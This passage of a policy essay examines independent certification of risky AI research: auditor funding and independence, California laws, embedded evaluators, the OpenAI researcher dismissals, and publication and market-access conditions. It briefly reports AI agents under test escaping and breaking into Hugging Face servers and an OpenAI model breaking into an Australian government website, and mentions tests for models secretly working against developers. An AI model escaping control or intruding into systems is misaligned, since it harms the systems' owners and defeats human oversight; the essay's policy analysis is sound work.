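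Auditing a verifier depends on measuring its accuracy. An auditor's pollution reading can be checked against another reading ten days later, but a verifier that underestimates the chance of a rare disaster may look accurate for years. Planted faults could test whether verifiers notice known problems, but not whether they would recognise a new kind of danger.

Defenders of licensing can also point to the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. That threat is credible if there are many verifiers but much weaker if there are only three. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers can be harsher than governments. They abandoned Arthur Andersen after its client Enron collapsed, but Enron's investors had already lost their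 money.

### California's laws and the question of payment

The version of SB 813 that became law in September 2026 is more modest. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to start selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, with advice from working groups. The official digest no longer mentions protection from lawsuits. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

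Neither law settles who should pay. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want AI companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

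An investigator can feel pressure to please the company it investigates even when that company pays it no fee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR investigated, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published a detailed report, and the gift does not show that METR softened it. But an investigator that needs that much help from a company has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

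Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't look for auditors who offer easier terms. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body for accounting, with the power to revoke accreditation.

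Other proposals go further on funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a national clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to rely on evaluators who control what they publish. The signatories also suggested that several groups examine each company, all with the same access as its own safety staff. If one group wrote a flattering report, the others could show what it had missed.

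California's governor asked four outside experts, including Hadfield, to help the state decide what to do next. The resulting report, published in November 2026, recommends replacing voluntary checks with compulsory standards and continuous independent oversight. Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. They would also have to send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

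CalMatters reports a recommendation that the state also consider assigning verifiers to companies itself. This would bring California closer to the Gujarat reform and meet part of Scholl's objection. Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

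Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A voluntary research certificate would avoid some of this problem, because a team that chose to seek advice has at least a little interest in hearing it.

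People also distrust auditors for reasons other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Pooled payment would not address that complaint. A certifier could respond by recruiting advisers with different views of AI risk and publishing their names, though this would make it harder to recruit advisers who need anonymity.

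### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the Trump administration on overseeing their AI models. According to a later White House statement, quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If each company picks and pays its auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat before the reform. The auditors may also start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

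Some companies have promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company would let evaluators such as METR verify that it keeps its safety commitments. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will receive some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers use, as each evaluation requires. This can include source code, training data and unfinished models.

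Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, so its role sounds more like a consultant's. A certifier should not let the expert who helps a team fix a problem also confirm that it is fixed, because few people judge their own advice strictly.

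An evaluator inside a company can see what never reaches a public repository, such as abandoned experiments and warnings that managers ignored. But working closely with people makes it harder to judge them. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), among others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since better incentives made the same auditors more truthful. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months with the same colleagues.

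Evaluators also need somebody to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her view and describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. OpenAI supports the bill. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the trial, so owners knew an honest report could have consequences.

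### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on the company's staff being willing to talk. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* recounts that OpenAI let METR's staff and a contractor work in its offices for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was their main technical contact. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

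Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the company put nothing in writing and never told him what he had said wrong, and talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that they worried other staff would now be afraid to speak.

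OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to working with outside assessors.

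Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports no more specific explanation from the company. A company does need to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back, at least formally, since METR was among the four organisations in November's agreements.

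The case could discourage staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell auditors as little as possible. A certifier could reduce this danger by agreeing with the laboratory, before an audit begins, on what staff may disclose and through which channel. The agreement could also require the laboratory to show an independent person which rule an employee had broken before punishing them for talking to the auditor.

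California's November report recommends extending the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. That would help people who leave a company before they feel able to speak. It would not by itself settle when a conversation with an invited auditor counts as a leak.

### What carries over to universities

The lessons about choosing and paying auditors apply to academic research with little change. Researchers would probably accept assigned auditors more readily than factory owners in Gujarat might have, because they are used to journals choosing their reviewers. The larger risk in academia is that advisers exchange favours or settle scores within a small field. Stanford's practice of pairing specialists with outsiders would reduce this risk more than pooled payment would.

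Inspection is much harder to transfer from companies to universities. A large company owns the computers its staff use and can record who copied which file. An academic team may have members at three universities in two countries, with the data on one person's laptop and the model on a rented server, so no single institution can give an auditor access to everything. An auditor could learn more from public files at a university than at a company, because universities publish most of their work, but the projects of greatest concern are the ones that someone decided not to publish.

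The cost would also rule out the most thorough methods. OpenAI's free credits for a single METR investigation were worth as much as 200 of the $2,000 expert reviews described earlier. Nobody will place an evaluator in a laboratory of five people. A random check there might be an hour of interviews and a search of the team's shared folders, which would catch careless breaches more often than determined ones.

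Reports from colleagues would therefore matter more in universities, but the people best placed to make them are poorly protected. An engineer who leaves an AI company can usually find work at another, whereas a doctoral student depends on one supervisor for funding, authorship and references, often for many years afterwards. Promising anonymity does little to protect a student in a four-person team, because the supervisor can guess who made the report. The certifier could wait several months and then present its check as a random one, so that the team wouldn't know a report had prompted it. But it can't wait that long if the student has reported a dangerous model that is already circulating.

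## Making certification a condition of publication, funding or market access

Voluntary certification only covers researchers who apply for it. It can still have an effect, as the open data badges at *Psychological Science* suggest. Gatekeepers could reach the remaining researchers by refusing to publish, fund or sell uncertified work. Such a requirement matters more when following expert advice could mean giving up the whole paper.

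### What a requirement changes

Since July 2005, medical journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused to publish a new clinical trial unless its researchers entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. Many researchers had ignored the existing registers, but registrations rose sharply once publication in a leading journal depended on them. But some teams registered late, some described their main outcome too vaguely for anyone to check, and some published a different outcome from the one they had registered.

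An editor can check a registration number and its date in a minute, so the rule is easy to apply, but researchers can also easily satisfy it with a poor entry. A risk certificate would depend on expert judgement, so a journal that required one would have to trust the certifier. The rule's timing is still worth copying. Editors see a trial only when it is over, but they influence what researchers do years earlier by requiring registration before enrolment. An AI conference could similarly require a certificate dated before any release, including a preprint.

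Scientists have also withheld dangerous results without being required to. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back work that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got their graphite measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But few people worked on the problem, and those who kept quiet feared the same enemy. There are far more AI researchers, and many see one another mainly as competitors.

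The force of a certification requirement depends on a laboratory's next best way to publish. Suppose a paper at a leading conference is worth 40 weeks of work to a laboratory, and the same paper posted only as a preprint is worth 25. If the conference requires a certificate, the laboratory loses the equivalent of 15 weeks by refusing to get one. If it would lose 30 weeks by following the advice, it will post the preprint instead. If every outlet required the certificate, the laboratory would lose all 40 weeks by refusing, so it would do better to comply.

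A laboratory might also fake compliance. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that faking takes one week and that a laboratory caught doing it suffers a penalty worth 20 weeks and also loses the value of the certificate.

| Who requires the certificate | Value of the certificate (weeks) | Gain from honest compliance (weeks) | Detection rate needed to deter faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | −18 | 34% |
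| One conference | 15 | −15 | 40% |
| Every outlet | 40 | 10 | 48% |

The laboratory complies honestly only in the last row, and only if the certifier catches nearly half of all fakers. A stronger requirement therefore needs stronger auditing. Otherwise, the requirement would stop honest researchers from publishing dangerous work but not dishonest ones.

If publication required a certificate, every published author would have one, so readers could no longer use it to tell which authors were careful. They would have to read what each certificate recorded about the expert risk advice.

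### Who could require it in AI research

No single body has the influence over AI research that a few leading journals have over clinical trials. Several bodies control something researchers want, but researchers can bypass each of them.

| Gatekeeper | What it controls | How a team could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Peer-reviewed publication, which helps researchers get jobs and grants | Post a preprint or an article on a company blog |
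| Funders | Grants, and often salaries | Find a company or another funder that sets no condition |
| Sites that host models and code | The easiest way to reach other developers | Use another site or the team's own server |
| Computing providers | Large training runs | Change provider, buy machines or train a smaller model |

Conferences have the most influence over academics, but they usually act late, since researchers often post a paper when they submit it. A rule about the certificate's date would help with authors who still want to present at the conference. It would have little effect on companies that don't need a conference. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website, and people all over the world read about it.

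A site that hosts models could ask for a certificate before it accepts an upload. It would have to decide which uploads need one, because checking every harmless model would overwhelm any certifier. Computing providers can see how much computing power a customer buys but generally not what it is for. A voice-cloning model that worries experts might need less computing power than a harmless model that predicts the weather.

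Funders can act earliest, before there are any results to suppress. In June 2024 NTI, which had earlier worked on the biosecurity seal, launched an agreement among funders of biology. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) names four founding signatories: NTI, CEPI (a coalition that funds vaccine development), the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio (a new philanthropic fund). They promised to review the safety and security of projects before funding them, and to assess afterwards whether the researchers had followed good practice. Each would write its own plan, put a person or team in charge, and share what it learned with other funders.

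The second promise is more unusual, because a funder that looks only at the proposal never finds out whether the researchers followed it. However, the commitments set no common threshold for refusing a grant and no penalty for a funder that neglects its reviews. Each signatory writes its own plan, much as members of Responsible Care chose their own targets. No government research agency was among the founders, so a scientist they turned down could still apply to much larger funders. It is unclear whether the Compact has changed what its members fund.

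CEPI noted that many funders did no rigorous biosecurity review and that there were no agreed best practices for one. A compact among AI funders would start with the same problem, though it could borrow from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. But much of the most powerful AI comes from companies that pay for their own research, so grant conditions don't affect them.

### From voluntary testing to market access

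For those companies, a comparable rule would make certification a condition of permission to sell. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models days after their launch, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide for two weeks. TechCentral reports that Anthropic complained of having no rules or protocol to follow in the negotiations. In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly arrangement.

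He wanted a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, companies would volunteer their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

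In the voluntary phase, Hassabis expected companies to take part because being tested would mark them as frontier companies. He called this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Such prestige could well attract companies, but it rewards them for having a powerful model, so a reckless company would gain as much of it as a careful one, and would gain it before anyone knew the test results. A certificate for following advice would have to make caution prestigious, which is harder because cautious companies often have less to show.

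TechCentral also quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, who thinks voluntary compliance produces only "a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed to the international bodies that set rules for banks and for fighting money laundering, which he thinks worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis's plan might meet this objection if it reached its second, compulsory phase. But companies would fund the body while it decided whether its tests were good enough to become compulsory, and some might prefer the voluntary phase to last.

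The idea has since moved away from government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was developing such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

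The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, making it something like an accreditation body. Nobody had explained how it would enforce any of this. FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires most American brokers to belong to it, and a body without government backing could not require anyone to join.

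Membership is another difficulty. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same plan, says that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the rules could later cover their models. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 also lists the founder of METR among possible scientific advisers, although it was unclear whether the group had approached everyone on its list. If METR later sought the authority's approval as an auditor, she would have to stay out of the decision.

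As of early December 2026, no one appears to have announced that the authority had opened. The separate White House accord is not a substitute, because none of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) makes a model's release depend on an auditor's findings.

Australia went further on 10 November, announcing that companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says a new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties", but the government had not yet decided how large they would be, when the requirement would start or which models it would cover. The announcement came after an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI told the government only in September,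 by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

A company could decide that the Australian market is too small to be worth the trouble. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) therefore proposes that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with members of the European Union and make access to their combined markets depend on testing before release and independent audits. *United States* (Tam) describes several bills in Congress with similar requirements, none of which had become law. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, though these check whether a developer complies with the law rather than approving each model.

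All these conditions apply to companies that sell products. A doctoral student who posts a voice-cloning method sells nothing, and Hassabis would also exempt academic systems. Market-access conditions could therefore support certification at the largest AI companies while leaving out most of the researchers the original proposal was meant to reach.

### Open inquiry

Conditions on publication could suppress useful work along with dangerous work. Cryptographers publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for flaws, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that weaknesses in AI models may go undetected without the same openness. If advisers made the voice-cloning team withhold its method, banks would find it harder to test their defences. Reviewers may also turn down work because it is unfamiliar or politically awkward. The institute favours stricter norms but worries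 that they could suppress information in the name of best practice.

One reply is that a team can still publish after waiting too long, but can't undo a release made too early. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which it is generally impossible to take a technology away from people once they can easily use it. This supports a delay when experts have a specific danger in mind. It does not justify holding back every paper that someone might misuse, because a security flaw that stays secret may also stay unrepaired.

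Better procedures could also lead researchers to share work they now keep to themselves. A company with a risky model may think it can release it only to everyone or to nobody. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended institutions to support careful kinds of release that would otherwise be "onerous and error-prone". With a trusted certifier to vet applicants, the company might let fifty outside researchers study the model. A certifier can relieve a company's fear of misuse, but a company protecting its trade secrets will still keep its model private.

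### Large laboratories and small ones

A requirement costs a small group proportionally more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested that the government have power to block a release. Soon afterwards David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

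A certifier would do better to exempt projects with little capacity for harm, whoever runs them, than to exempt small developers, as Hassabis would. Safety advocates argue that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Four people made a voice-cloning model, for example, so a developer's size is a poor guide to the harm its models could do. The certifier should let funders pay to certify the projects that aren't exempt.

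Delays and unfamiliarity with the process are harder to offset with subsidies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute fears that stricter norms would particularly hurt new researchers in countries where AI research is just beginning, because they may not know what reviewers expect. It responds that caution could produce better innovation. That may be true overall, but it wouldn't help a student in Nairobi whose first paper misses a deadline. It would be more practical to offer researchers free advice before submission, from advisers in their own region where possible. A conference could also keep the certificate optional until researchers everywhere had a realistic chance of getting one.

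### Power over what people publish

Whoever decides which research needs approval can also decide whose work is published. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. His company competes with those laboratories, so he has a commercial reason to object, and they have one to write rules that suit themselves. TechCentral makes a similar point about countries that use advanced AI without building it. Hassabis's plan gave no African government a voice in a body that could decide which models reach Africa.

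If one certifier served every major conference in an academic field, a few advisers could hold back a whole line of research by repeatedly asking for more changes. Having several certifiers would spread this power, as long as researchers could not choose among them.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a record of rejected papers, which could expose bias, but publishing it would be too risky when the research is dangerous. A certifier could instead publish refusal rates by country, type of institution and field, and let an outside panel read the confidential files. Readers might notice, for instance, that universities were refused twice as often as companies for similar work, though with only a few refusals a year, such patterns could easily arise by chance.

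### Work that goes elsewhere

Researchers who can't meet a condition may publish somewhere that has none. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called this a "black market" for research. It warned that rejected work could become more dangerous there, because it would escape the criticism that mainstream research receives. A requirement could even drive out the projects that most need advice, since their authors would lose the most by following it.

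The institute thought this unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies, and in its view they need reputable publications to advance their careers, so an unapproved paper would be of little use to them. It also argued that a rejected paper attracts less attention than one in a respected journal, and attention helps dangerous ideas spread.

Neither reply is fully convincing today. A preprint with thousands of readers can do a lot for a career, and company researchers can impress their employer with work that nobody outside the company sees. The institute itself observed that the press had widely covered dubious papers from preprint servers and weak journals. A criminal can use a method that works whether or not the paper passed peer review. The risk of evasion is therefore greatest for striking results with working code, which can find an audience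 without a conference.

Conferences can close some of the gaps. The institute wanted authors to disclose where they had submitted a paper before, why it was rejected and what they had changed since, which would make it harder to try one venue after another. Certifiers could combine this with the "no undercut" principle from biosecurity. A certifier might still offer late advice on work released entirely outside the system. The team could no longer earn a full certificate, but it might agree to take down the trained model before too many people had copied it.

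### What American law allows

In the United States, a private journal can turn down a paper for almost any reason, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private publishers. The amendment would apply, however, to a law that required approval before publication.

American courts are deeply suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The first of two policies that Mark and Scher consider would classify AI research, making some findings secret even if private scientists discovered them. Since the First Amendment protects academic research, they think courts would treat this as a "classic" prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It probably couldn't show this for work on voice cloning,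 because the harm depends on what many other people do later.

The second policy would require approval before a developer releases a trained model. Mark and Scher expect this policy to survive a First Amendment challenge more easily. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Even if courts protected the weights too, Mark and Scher think they would probably accept a licensing procedure with proper safeguards for developers. This is a prediction, because the law on software remains unsettled. In the 1990s an academic named Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

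This distinction fits the 2019 survey, in which far fewer researchers insisted on sharing trained models than on describing methods. A government condition would be easiest to defend legally, and most acceptable to researchers, if it covered models but not papers. A voluntary certificate or a private conference's rule could still cover both.

Mark and Scher say Congress would need to pass a new law for either policy, because courts do not let agencies assume such large powers for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it restricts sensitive nuclear research even outside government. Mark and Scher also warn that the ordinary rulemaking process may be too slow for AI, because developers might have moved on to another kind of model by the time an agency had defined a dangerous one.

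Competition law limits the conditions that private bodies can impose. If rival companies agree not to deal with anyone who lacks a certificate, a court may treat the agreement as an attempt to keep out competitors. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that leading laboratories could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. A certifier that is independent of the companies and applies criteria open to every applicant would probably attract less suspicion than one run by its largest member companies.

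### Between a badge and a requirement

A gatekeeper can give certified researchers an advantage without excluding everyone else. This raises fewer legal difficulties and leaves people a way to publish when the certifier is wrong. Under a similar option for the biosecurity seal, suppliers would serve its holders faster.

The simplest version for AI is faster review. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how boards that protect human subjects already sort proposals into exempt, expedited and full review. If expert advisers had already examined a paper for misuse, a journal could skip that part of its own review and publish a few weeks sooner. Researchers who fear that others will publish first might value those weeks highly. This would work less well at conferences, which mostly publish on fixed dates. Either would have to be sure that the advisers caught at least as much as its own reviewers.

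Access to restricted data could be worth more. A telephone company might share recordings of real frauds only with certified laboratories, and the voice-cloning team could use them to build a detector. Because the laboratory would keep needing the data, the certifier could threaten to end its access, which is a heavier penalty than removing a badge from an old paper. This incentive would not affect laboratories that have no use for the data or can buy something similar elsewhere.

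Protection from lawsuits appeals mainly to companies, because doctoral students are rarely sued over preprints. A narrower protection than the one in California's original bill would shield a developer only from the claim that it failed to consult experts, and only if it had told those experts everything relevant. Victims could still sue over the harm itself, and the developer would have a reason to be frank with its advisers.

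These advantages would probably not persuade a laboratory that stands to lose 30 weeks of work, but they could persuade one that stands to lose 10. The certifier would learn from those cases whether its advice was good enough to impose on other laboratories.
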